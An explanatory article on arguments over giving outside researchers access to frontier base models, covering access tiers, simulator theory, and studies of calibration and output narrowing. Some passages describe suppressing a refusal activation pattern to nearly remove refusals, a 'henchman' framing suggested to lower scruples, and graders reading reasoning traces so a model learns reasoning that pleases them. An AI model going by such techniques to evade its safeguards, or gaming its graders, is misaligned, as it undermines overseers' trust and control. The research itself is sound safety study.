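# Arguments over giving outside researchers access to frontier base models

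## Base models and the ways of giving access to them

A base model is a language model that has completed only pretraining, the long first stage in which a developer trains it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Few people outside the companies that develop base models ever use one. Public chatbots and coding agents began as base models and then went through post-training, in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Some researchers want to study frontier models, the most capable models of the day, as they were before post-training. The companies that own these models have mostly kept the base versions private, and they disagree with the researchers about how much such study would teach and how much harm it could do.

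### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which a model may handle as "com", "put" and "ation". For any run of tokens, the model computes a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

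$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. As $T$ falls towards zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches 1. A program draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. It can repeat these steps to produce text of any length.

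In pretraining, the developer runs the model over existing text and adjusts its weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of that probability, because the log-probability of a whole passage is then just the sum over its tokens:

$$\log p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

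Nothing in this objective rewards helpfulness or truth. It rewards a good guess at how a text of this sort goes on.

Given the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?", an assistant would tell the user to blot the stain, use cold water and avoid rubbing. A base model would continue the text, which could come from many kinds of document. It might write "My landlord is coming on Friday and I've already tried salt", since people who post such questions on forums tend to explain themselves next. Sampled again, it might produce four more household questions, as if the line came from the contents page of a cleaning guide. To get the advice from a base model, researchers have to write the opening of a document in which the advice would naturally follow, such as a heading from a housekeeping manual and the words "To remove red wine from wool,".

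### Base, mid-trained, helpful-only and deployed models

Many developers now insert a stage between pretraining and post-training. In mid-training they carry on training the model, but on a smaller and more selected mixture, heavy in mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The word is young. *OctoThinker* (2025) passes on a report that it first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition, and settles on any phase between the other two that uses less data than pretraining and more than post-training. A mid-trained checkpoint is the copy of the weights that a developer saves at the end of this phase. ("Checkpoint" by itself means a saved copy from any point in training. When OpenAI writes, in OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, that outside testers of GPT-5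 had early checkpoints, the word alone does not tell anyone that these were base models.)

A helpful-only model, unlike a base model, is a post-trained assistant that follows instructions but has had little or no training to refuse. It is often not a stage in making the finished product. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that developers may train for several goals at once, including refusal, and then have to build a helpful-only version specially for testing. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, evaluation teams should get, as appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, "if it exists" (quoted in a comment on *Model access for third parties*, a mid-2026 post on the forum LessWrong). Bowen and colleagues also found that models Meta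 described as tested "without guardrails" still refused some requests.

Customers use the deployed assistant, which has been trained to refuse some requests. The company usually adds instructions that the user does not see and classifiers, which are separate models that screen prompts and replies. A refusal can come from the assistant model itself or from a classifier, and outsiders may not be able to tell which.

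Base models are used very differently from helpful-only models, though people often group the two together because neither has had much training to refuse. A helpful-only model carries out requests, while a base model continues a document, so the user has to write one that the wanted text would follow. The companies also seem to have treated them differently. A commenter on the LessWrong post recalls that outsiders could get access to GPT-4's base model by asking, while helpful-only models were kept internal.

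The term "base model" can also mislead readers. In *Deprecations*, OpenAI's schedule of model retirements, it means the model a customer starts from when fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen data). That can be a finished assistant such as gpt-5.4-mini, which is not a base model in the sense used in this debate.

### Which checkpoint is "the base model"?

The line between a base model and the post-trained models built from it has blurred because developers now put instruction-like text into the last part of base training. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models whose makers published every stage, checkpoint and data set. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the model released as "Base" was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mid-trained on 100 billion, and then trained on 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents, depending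 on the model's size. To prepare the model for post-training, the developers put instruction data and "thinking traces" (the step-by-step reasoning that newer assistants write before they answer) into the mid-training mixture. Olmo 3's predecessor, Olmo 2, had a similar mixture. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reproduces the recipe, which includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of instruction data.

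Mid-training makes up under 2 per cent of Olmo 3's tokens, but it comes near the end of the base model's training, and developers choose the data mixture because it changes what the model can do. Someone who finds that Olmo 3 Base answers questions tidily therefore cannot attribute that to ordinary web text alone.

Averaging adds a further complication, because the resulting model isn't the direct output of any single training run. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes running mid-training three times on slightly different data, then averaging the three sets of weights equally. It reports that the averaged model outperformed each of the original three. Olmo 2's developers similarly averaged three checkpoints for the smallest of their three models and four for each of the larger ones.

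Anyone who asks a company for "the base model" has to say which checkpoint they need, and that depends on the research question. Researchers studying what ordinary human text teaches a model need the last checkpoint before instruction data was added to training. If they are studying what post-training changes, they need the checkpoint from which post-training began, because comparing with an earlier one would mix the effects of two stages. In both cases they also need some account of the data used up to that point.

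Unclear information about how models were trained has already hampered research. Bucknall and Trager cite a team that declined to compare OpenAI's InstructGPT with its GPT-3 models because it could not establish that the two families shared a base model. They also cite an author who attributed a model's behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had not been trained that way.

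### What a researcher may do with a model

Access arrangements differ in which model a researcher gets and in what the researcher may do with it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides the permitted uses into three classes. Black-box access lets an outsider only send prompts and examine outputs. Grey-box access also gives a limited view of the model's workings, such as log-probabilities or some internal values, and lets the outsider fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access lets the outsider inspect and alter the whole system.

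| Permission | What it allows | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Sample text | Send prompts, by the thousand if need be, and collect what the model writes | Black-box |
| Read log-probabilities | See how probable the model makes each possible next token, including tokens it hardly ever produces | Grey-box |
| Fine-tune | Train the model further on chosen data and observe what changes | Grey-box; white-box if the researcher also sets the training objective |
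| Inspect internals | Look at activations, the values a model computes on the way to an output, and at gradients, which show how training on an example would shift the weights | Grey-box for some activations; white-box for everything |
| Change internals | Switch off or overwrite parts of the computation while the model runs, to find out what they do | White-box |
| Hold the weights | Run, alter and copy the model on one's own machines, for good | White-box, with no company in between |

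Log-probabilities let a tester measure how likely a rare output is with far fewer runs than sampling takes. Suppose a model would produce one particular dangerous sentence once in a million tries. A tester who can only sample needs about three million draws to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. A tester with log-probabilities can run the sentence through the model once and add up the values for its tokens to calculate how likely it is.

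Researchers can do white-box work without holding the weights themselves. Charnock and colleagues note that a company can keep the weights on its own servers and let researchers work on site or through an API (an interface that takes requests from outside programs). Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Release* that researchers who hold the weights can keep the same version for as long as the work takes and fine-tune it without restriction, but the developer can no longer monitor what anyone does with it. Researchers who hold the weights also need hardware to run them. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, needs at least eight top-end graphics chips even in compressed form, which cost some $200,000 before the cost of servers. Many university groups can therefore download weights of that size but cannot run them.

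The two questions are independent. A researcher could have black-box access to a base model, typing in the start of a document and reading the continuation, or white-box access to a deployed assistant. Published lists of what outsiders need tend to mix the two questions and, in doing so, omit base models. Charnock and colleagues include helpful-only models and checkpoints from various points in training among the black-box methods, but do not name base models. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an older list, includes requests for early access, fine-tuning, helpful-only models, switched-off filters, log-probabilities and activations. A base model would count as a checkpoint under Charnock and colleagues' scheme, but a company could satisfy most of either list without providing one.

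### Where the companies stand in late 2026

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* credited three of eight leading developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai, with publishing the weights of a frontier model. It listed only weaker open-weight models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Alibaba, and none for Anthropic. It did record that one outside researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, had employee-level access at Anthropic in 2024. Open-weight releases do not always include the base model. Alibaba never released one for Qwen 3 32B, according to Ettinger and colleagues.

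OpenAI has been narrowing what outsiders can do through its API. It set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and babbage-002, two small, old base models, and recommended small assistant models as replacements. It is also phasing out self-serve fine-tuning. It closed the service to new customers in May 2026, and under its schedule as of November, existing customers cannot start new jobs after 6 January 2027.

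AI companies have widened their offers of other kinds of access. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers*, reported a programme that would start with 10,000 academics that summer. As its name, ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, indicates, it offers the assistant. In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, said that they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies, and a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions in response, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). A week later Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that neither company would let the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examine its new models. By contrast, Ai2, the non-profit institute that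 makes Olmo, announced a week of fully open releases on 30 November 2026. As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no public scheme that gives researchers the base models beneath their current flagships, though private arrangements may exist.

The people asking for access are mostly academics, independent safety researchers and outside evaluators, and the models they want belong to a handful of companies. The researchers fear that only those companies' employees will be able to study the important questions. Seven of the twelve researchers Bucknall and Trager interviewed, all primarily academics, said that access often decides whether a project happens, and the LessWrong post predicts that the gap between insiders and outsiders will grow. According to Charnock and colleagues, the companies fear that a malicious outsider could use a model without refusals for a cyberattack,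 and that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. They also worry that evaluators who work for several companies may carry know-how between them, and that they may not have enough staff time to supervise access.

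## Why researchers who study simulation want base models

Some researchers want base models for a reason that has little to do with refusals. They think of a base model as a system that can write as almost anyone, and of the assistant as one character among those it can write. If they are right, post-training hides most of what they want to study. Their argument has three premises:

1. A base model estimates how a text would go on, whoever or whatever was producing it.
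2. Post-training narrows those estimates towards the replies of one assistant.
3. Telling the assistant to play someone else does not fully undo the narrowing.

If all three claims hold, researchers need a base model to answer some questions about prediction and simulated characters. Most published measurements concern the narrowing. Sceptics mainly dispute the claim about instructions, because today's assistants play other people rather well.

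### Simulators and conditioning

The pseudonymous researcher janus made the best-known case for this view of base models in "Simulators", an essay published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Earlier writers on AI safety had sorted imagined AI systems into agents that pursue a goal unprompted, genies that carry out an order and wait for the next, and oracles that answer questions. janus argued that models like GPT are none of these (summarized in *janus simulators* on the blog Astral Codex Ten). The essay compares the model to a law of physics, which governs the motion of both rocks and people without sharing the people's goals. Similarly, a base model can continue a murderer's confession or a tax form without having either author's aims. janus calls the model the simulator and the characters it writes simulacra.

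Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, made the idea more exact. They start from a model that predicts what a camera will show next. To predict well, it needs some representation of the world in front of the lens and of the camera itself. For a language model the "camera" is the whole process by which events become text on the internet and then, after scraping and filtering, training data. A prompt is a stretch of footage. The model works back to the situations that could have produced it, then forward to what would follow. In an idealised form:

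$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_s P(s \mid x)\,P(y \mid s, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a continuation, and $s$ a possible situation behind the text, such as who is writing and why. Suppose a restaurant review opens "We waited forty minutes for a table", which makes an angry reviewer 60 per cent likely and a happy one 40 per cent. Suppose also that "and it was worth it" follows this opening in 5 per cent of angry reviews and 50 per cent of happy ones. The phrase then has a probability of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 23 per cent. If a one-star rating above the review makes an angry author 95 per cent likely, the probability of the phrase drops to about 7 per cent. The rating changes the prediction by changing the likely author, which Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning.

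A model can be conditioned only on observations. Typing "New York Times" above a paragraph conditions the model on the existence of a text with that heading, which could be a parody. The result also depends on the information the model already has. Hubinger and colleagues imagine conditioning a model on the observation that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about Hubinger might predict that he had gone home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might predict that there had been an earthquake.

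None of this proves that base models work this way. Hubinger and colleagues list rival accounts, including that a model is a loose collection of heuristics or an agent with its own aims, and say only that current models are "plausibly well-described" as predictors. But they reject the idea that a large model simulates only an author, because what people write depends on their surroundings.

A researcher could test janus's version by changing the character while keeping the task the same. For example, they could present one algebra problem as the work of a professor and then of a struggling pupil, and see whether the model's accuracy changes. They could also look for a preference that stays the same across hundreds of characters. Finding one in a base model would count against the simulator view, but finding one in an assistant would mean little, since developers train assistants to have a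 stable character. Permission to sample text from a base model would be enough for both experiments.

Hubinger and colleagues set out a longer research programme. They want to know whether signs of goal-directed behaviour increase with the size of a pretrained model, and to test what they call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common form of post-training in which people rate replies and the developer trains the model towards the highly rated ones. The hypothesis is that this training is one more way of conditioning the pretrained model. If so, for anything the assistant does, some prompt should get its base model to do the same, and further fine-tuning should bring back predictions that the assistant no longer makes. Both tests require access to the base model and the assistant trained from it. Looking for traces of prediction in a model's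 internal structure would also require white-box access.

These researchers also ask which author a model is predicting when it writes. Hubinger and colleagues hope to use predictors to write the research that capable humans would eventually produce. But the most likely author of a sufficiently advanced result may be an AI, possibly a hostile one, and an accurate predictor would then write what that AI would write. They propose telling models that someone has built molecular nanotechnology, then measuring whether the models attribute it to people or to machines. They would also compare increasingly strange prompts, from a fall in chip production to a world in which every AI has melted. An assistant is poorly suited to these experiments because its developer has usually trained it to describe itself as an AI.

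### Calibration before and after post-training

If a base model really estimates how texts go on, its probabilities should match how often things turn out as predicted. This property is called calibration. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model gives a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent are right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

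$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 50 of them, its confidence averages 0.6 and it gets 30 right, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is zero. On the other 50, its confidence averages 0.9 and it gets 40 right, a gap of 0.1. Its calibration error is the weighted average of these gaps, 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the model gets the same 70 questions right after post-training but gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, its accuracy is unchanged but its calibration error rises to 0.25.

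The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) contains the best-known measurement. On part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, pretrained GPT-4 had an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training the error was 0.074, about ten times as large. Researchers still cite these figures, but they describe one model from 2023, and OpenAI, which held both versions, made the comparison itself. The report also found that post-training helped on TruthfulQA, a test built around tempting falsehoods. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and training on human feedback improved it substantially. Both results fit the simulator view, since a good predictor of web text would often repeat popular mistakes.

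Some kinds of training may damage calibration because they don't reward a model for assigning accurate probabilities. Pretraining does, because it uses a proper loss, which is lowest when the model assigns the true probabilities. If a sentence ends one way 70 per cent of the time, the model does best by giving that ending a probability of 70 per cent. When training rewards the better of two answers, the model does best by always giving the preferred one. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested this on three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. The base version and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with a proper loss, were better calibrated than a version further trained on preferences between answers, which was badly miscalibrated.

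*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite in a newer model family, Qwen3. The post-trained models had lower calibration error than their base versions at every size compared, under all three methods of measuring confidence, and were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The effect of post-training on calibration seems to depend on the training recipe and perhaps on how researchers measure confidence, so nobody can infer from GPT-4's figures how post-training affected another company's model.

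### How far the output narrows

Calibration on exam questions is an indirect test, because each question has one right answer. The simulator argument is about cases with many reasonable continuations, and there the theory predicts narrowing directly. RLHF usually rewards a model for replies that raters like while penalising it for drifting too far from its starting point. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give the optimum of that trade-off:

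$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0(x)$ is the probability that the starting model gives reply $x$, $r(x)$ is the reply's reward, and a smaller $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose three replies start at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, and raters reward only the first, with a reward of 1. Its share rises to 73 per cent at $\beta = 1$ and to 98 per cent at $\beta = 0.25$. The formula has the form of a probability update on learning that raters would approve, which is why Hubinger and colleagues could think of RLHF as conditioning. In principle one could divide out the reward factor and recover the original distribution, but outsiders do not know the reward, and real training does not reach the optimum exactly.

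West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, looked for the effect in Llama 3.1, an open-weight family from Meta. They compared the base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with Meta's own assistant and three made with a public recipe called Tulu. Each model picked a random whole number from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The assistants kept choosing 7, and most were at least ten times further from an even spread than their base model. The base model also chose 7 more often than any other number, so post-training seems to have exaggerated a bias that was already there. When the models wrote ten numbers in a row, a truly random source most often produced three repeats, and so did the base model. The assistants most often produced none. (This made some of the larger assistants' overall counts more even than the base model's, which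 is a warning against judging randomness by counts alone.)

West and Potts then had the models play games in which a predictable player loses. Each model's opponent was a program that could see the model's probabilities and played the best reply to its most likely move.

| 70-billion-parameter model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random player | 0.0 | 71.4 |
| Base | −15.0 | 51.0 |
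| Tulu, trained on example answers only | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, with preference training added | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Meta's assistant | −50.1 | −38.0 |

The scores are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. The base model falls well short of random play, but the gap between it and the assistants in hide and seek is very large.

West and Potts also ran a smaller test on poetry. The base model and two assistants each wrote five poems on each of four subjects, and people compared the poems in pairs. A base-model poem was judged the most original on all four subjects, but the most pleasant on none and the overall favourite on only one. Much post-training optimises for what people prefer, so West and Potts suspect that it favours pleasant writing at the expense of original writing. Four subjects are too few to show how general the result is.

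A more recent study, Jang, Kim and Lee's *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), shows where in post-training the narrowing happens. They told models to answer at random according to a stated distribution, such as A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. They ran each prompt 200 times and measured the total variation distance between the target and the answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A model that always answers A in this example scores 0.3, and a perfect one scores 0. Averaged over five target distributions, the distance rose from 0.19 in the base model to 0.34 in the assistant for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B.

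Jang and colleagues could measure each stage of training separately in Olmo 2 because the model is fully open. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Extra training alone does not seem to be the cause, because a Qwen model trained on trillions of additional tokens, mostly code, scored 0.168, slightly better than its base. In another experiment, which requires both the base and post-trained weights, they computed the difference between the two sets and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The distance grew with the amount added, and it kept growing when they added more than the full difference that produces the released model.

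The base models that Jang and colleagues tested are not reliable samplers either, since all of them failed on the targets with five unequal options. The mid-training of Olmo 2's base model had also already included instruction data, so the figure of 0.236 may itself include some narrowing.

### Standing in for survey respondents and players

Many social scientists now ask language models to answer questionnaires in the role of various people, either to replace some human respondents or to pilot a study. If post-training has narrowed the range of answers, the simulated respondents will agree with each other more than real people do.

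Jang and colleagues put 100 questions from American opinion surveys to GPT-4o, an OpenAI assistant, asking it to answer as people described by race, sex, age, education, income and party. They repeated each combination of question and person 50 times, and in 57 per cent of combinations the model gave the same answer every time. The pooled answers of 100 simulated people were an average distance of 0.46 from the real survey results. In this part of the study, the researchers could not compare GPT-4o with its base model because the base model is private.

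Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs of open-weight base and post-trained models on 10,050 decisions by people who had played bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games. At each decision, they gave the model the game so far and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the possible moves. The base model's predictions correlated better with what people did in 213 comparisons, and the post-trained model's in 22.

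The result reversed when there was no history to learn from. Post-trained models predicted people's choices better than base models did, by 57 to 14 on one-shot matrix games and by 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. Even in the bargaining game they were ahead in the opening round, by 61 to 32, but they were behind by 82 to 4 from the second round on. Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training pulls predictions towards how people ought to act. People roughly do act that way in a textbook game played once, but after a few rounds they bluff and retaliate, and base models predict that behaviour better. The reversal is also evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that post-training makes models worse at everything.

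The best assistant did much better than the best base model in *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), but post-training may explain only a small part of the gap. *SimBench* tested how well 45 models could predict a group's answers, using 20 sets of human data that ranged from opinion polls to moral dilemmas. A score of 100 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than spreading the answers evenly. The best assistant, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, Olmo 2 32B, scored 15.9. But those models differ greatly in strength, and Claude's base model was not available. A post-trained version of the same Olmo model scored 19.8, only about four points more than the base model. Every question in *SimBench* also stands alone, and Shapira and colleagues too found assistants ahead on that kind of task.

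Within 13 matched pairs, the effect of post-training depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when the answers are evenly spread. Where people nearly all agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss beyond that. In a statistical breakdown, post-training's direct effect, probably better instruction-following, added 6.5 points, while narrower output subtracted 1.7. Post-training therefore helped on average but lowered scores on the most divisive questions, which survey researchers have the most reason to ask.

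### What janus saw in GPT-4's base model

These comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions all use open-weight models, except for OpenAI's own figures for GPT-4. Outsiders have mostly had to rely on anecdotes about companies' own frontier base models. The fullest come from janus, one of a few outside researchers to whom OpenAI gave access to the GPT-4 base model. In 2023, janus posted notes on it in *impressions from base gpt 4*, a discussion thread on LessWrong.

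janus found that the model inferred a good deal about whoever had written its prompt. After a few paragraphs of careful prose by janus, it continued in a similar voice and with similar opinions. Its errors had a pattern. It tended to date the text to 2020 or 2021 and to treat everything as a LessWrong post. Given less text, it made janus more typical than the real person, with a more conventional background and more ordinary reasons for being interested in GPT. These errors largely went away as janus wrote more. "It's like the model just needs more evidence that you're not a stereotype," janus wrote. Conditioning would produce exactly this pattern, with a guess near the average that sharpens as evidence comes in.

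The notes also describe a model that was harder to steer than its predecessors. Older base models would continue past a contradiction in the prompt, often by making the text dreamlike. GPT-4's base model tended to go wrong when a prompt had flaws that the story did not explain. Sometimes it wrote a complaint about the gibberish and then produced an end-of-document marker. If the prompt contained text by a post-trained model, the continuation often became just as monotonous. Gwern, another pseudonymous writer, suggested in the same thread that a stronger model trained on cleaner data would make sharper predictions, and so would treat every detail of a prompt, even an accidental one, as evidence about the prompt's source.

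Notes like these can suggest what to measure and show that a behaviour occurs, but not how often. janus typically had the model write four continuations of about 100 tokens, chose the most interesting and continued from there, so the final text reflects janus's taste as well as the model's abilities. janus was also waiting for OpenAI's permission to share any output, so readers had none to check. janus had published a lot online, so recognising that style may take less inference than working out who a stranger is.

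A proper experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could collect passages by several hundred people, famous and obscure, written after the base model's training data ends. They could then remove the names and record the log-probability the model gives to each author's age, profession and country as the passage gets longer. Running the same passages through the assistant would show what post-training had changed. Researchers could also shuffle a growing share of the sentences to study sensitivity to incoherence. Grey-box access to both models would be enough for these tests.

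### Asking the assistant to simulate

A sceptic can accept all the evidence of narrowing and still doubt that anyone needs the base model, since an assistant will describe other people if asked. The best evidence for this comes from Jang and colleagues. GPT-4o could not produce a 70/30 split one answer at a time, but when they asked it to write down the distribution, it was almost exactly right. Over five tasks, the average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03. On the opinion surveys, the same change reduced the distance from the real results from 0.46 to 0.22. The knowledge had survived post-training, and a differently worded request retrieved it. Hu and colleagues also found that assistants do much better when they state percentages in words than when researchers read off their token probabilities, and Claude's lead on *SimBench* depends on stated percentages.

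That last finding weakens Shapira and colleagues' case for base models, because they read token probabilities from both kinds of model. They also tried other wordings, and the base models still won by 105 to 3 in bargaining and negotiation when the models were told to predict what a human would do. Giving the models personalities such as "selfish" or "emotional" made hardly any difference. But the researchers did not ask the assistants to state percentages, so the size of the base models' lead in repeated games is uncertain until someone does.

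Defenders of base-model access reply that the assistant may bias its own descriptions. *SimBench* provides some evidence of this. Even the best assistants were very bad at predicting how people respond to questionnaires on Machiavellian attitudes and conspiracy theories, and often did worse than a prediction that spread answers evenly across the options. Hu and colleagues think that training models against such views may make them worse at simulating people who hold them. But their chart of scores by data set includes only the five best models, all of them assistants, so it doesn't show whether base versions do any better. If the base versions do just as badly, the cause is the pretraining text or the questionnaires.

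Asking for a description also works only when someone can list the possible answers. A researcher who wants to have a simulated person argue through a long negotiation, or to generate a thousand different diaries of the same week, needs the model to produce the variety itself. Jang and colleagues tried to restore some of that variety by changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls. This reduced the distance on the opinion surveys from 0.46 to 0.36, which was still much worse than the distance for the single description.

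A strong assistant is currently the better tool for forecasting a poll, so a social scientist who wants good estimates has little reason to campaign for base models. The case for base models is stronger for long interactions and divisive questions, and strongest where the pretrained distribution is the object of study, as it is for Hubinger and colleagues. The matched comparisons mostly involve models far smaller than those at the frontier, and whether the smaller models can stand in for the larger ones is a separate dispute. West and Potts claim that current post-training may remove valuable abilities, and only the companies can now check that at the frontier. They do not want untested base models released to the general public.

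## Telling what pretraining put in from what later training added

Jang and colleagues could show where Olmo 2's output narrowed because they ran the same test on every stage of the model. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models produce their behaviour, want to trace many other behaviours this way. When an assistant flatters its user, the flattery could come from the human text in pretraining or from raters who enjoyed being flattered, and nobody can tell which by studying the assistant alone. A developer can change the ratings if preference training caused the flattery, but may have to change the pretraining data if it came from there.

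### What the comparison requires

Researchers run a test on a base model and again on the assistant, then attribute the difference to post-training. This works only if the developer trained the assistant from that same base model. The team that gave up comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 could not establish that this was true of the two models.

Researchers also need to know what the later training consisted of, and developers sometimes get this wrong themselves. In some of OpenAI's recent reinforcement learning, the models that scored the replies could also read the step-by-step reasoning behind them, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. Anthropic made the same mistake with several models. A reward given on that basis could teach a model to write reasoning that pleases a grader. Anyone comparing such a model before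 and after reinforcement learning might then blame the method in general for the effect of an accident. (In OpenAI's case the reviewer mostly agreed with the company's analysis, which included evidence that the reasoning was still useful for monitoring.)

Prompt format is a more common source of error. Assistants normally receive a conversation in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks who is speaking. Many base models have seen little text in that layout, so researchers give them a plain-text dialogue instead, which changes the model and the prompt at once. Let $S(m,f)$ be the score of model $m$ in format $f$, with $A$ for the assistant, $B$ for the base model, $c$ for the chat template and $p$ for plain text. Then:

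$$S(A,c)-S(B,p) = \bigl[S(A,c)-S(A,p)\bigr] + \bigl[S(A,p)-S(B,p)\bigr]$$

Suppose the assistant refuses 90 of 100 requests in its template and 70 in plain text, and the base model refuses 30 in plain text. The format accounts for 20 points of the 60-point gap, and later training accounts for the other 40. Separating the two requires running the assistant without its template, which customers of a hosted assistant usually cannot do because the company's software adds the template and often hidden instructions.

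A recent model's pretraining data probably includes many ChatGPT replies that people have posted online, besides any instruction data that developers add on purpose, as Olmo 3's developers did. In the comparison, habits that began in another model's post-training would then seem to come from pretraining.

Researchers can't tell which mechanism a model uses from its outputs alone, because different mechanisms can produce the same sentence. To show that an assistant relies on something its base model already had, they have to inspect and change the activations of both models.

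### Refusals in base models

Refusal is a good test case because many researchers assumed that models learned it only in post-training. In 2024, interpretability researchers checked this on three small open-weight models: Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion and Meta's LLaMA 1 with 7 billion. They gave each base model 100 harmful requests from a public test set and always took the most probable next token. They counted an answer as a refusal if it opened with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48 per cent of the requests, and the chat models trained from them refused 90 per cent.

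The researchers then examined the models' activations, where earlier work on chat models had found one pattern that largely controls whether a model refuses. In Qwen and Gemma, this pattern transferred between the chat model and the base model. Strengthening it made the base models refuse more than 88 per cent of the harmful requests, and some harmless ones, whether the pattern came from the chat model or the base model. Suppressing it almost eliminated those two base models' refusals. The researchers concluded that post-training had mostly strengthened a mechanism already present in the base models.

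LLaMA 1 refused about half the requests, but suppressing the pattern did not stop the refusals. The chat model wrote long moral explanations when it refused, while the base model was blunt and often said that it did not understand or did not know how. The researchers called these "incompetent refusals".

LLaMA 1 is also the only one of the three whose training data predates ChatGPT, so the neat results for Qwen and Gemma may partly reflect assistant text in their pretraining data. Readers of the study pointed to developers' reports that Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write some of the pretraining text for Qwen 2, the next version, and mixed in instruction data. Alibaba may have done the same for Qwen 1.5. The reports also say that Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which could have removed many examples of people complying with harmful requests. But LLaMA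 1 is also weaker than Gemma 2, and three models are too few to separate these explanations.

One of the researchers later tried Pythia 12B, which was trained on a public collection of text that predates ChatGPT. Given a plain dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model refused 13 per cent of the harmful requests. When the researcher added two introductory sentences describing the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite, the model refused all the requests, though many of the refusals were incompetent. Those two sentences raised the refusal rate by 87 percentage points without any training, while the average gap between the base and chat models in the main experiment was 42 points.

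According to the simulator view, a base model may refuse a harmful request addressed to a polite AI assistant because it predicts what such a character would say. One commenter suggested that the model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman". Researchers could test this by changing only the label of the character responding to the requests. If the refusal rate changed with the label, that would mean the model had learned in pretraining which characters tend to refuse, and that post-training had determined which of the characters it responds as.

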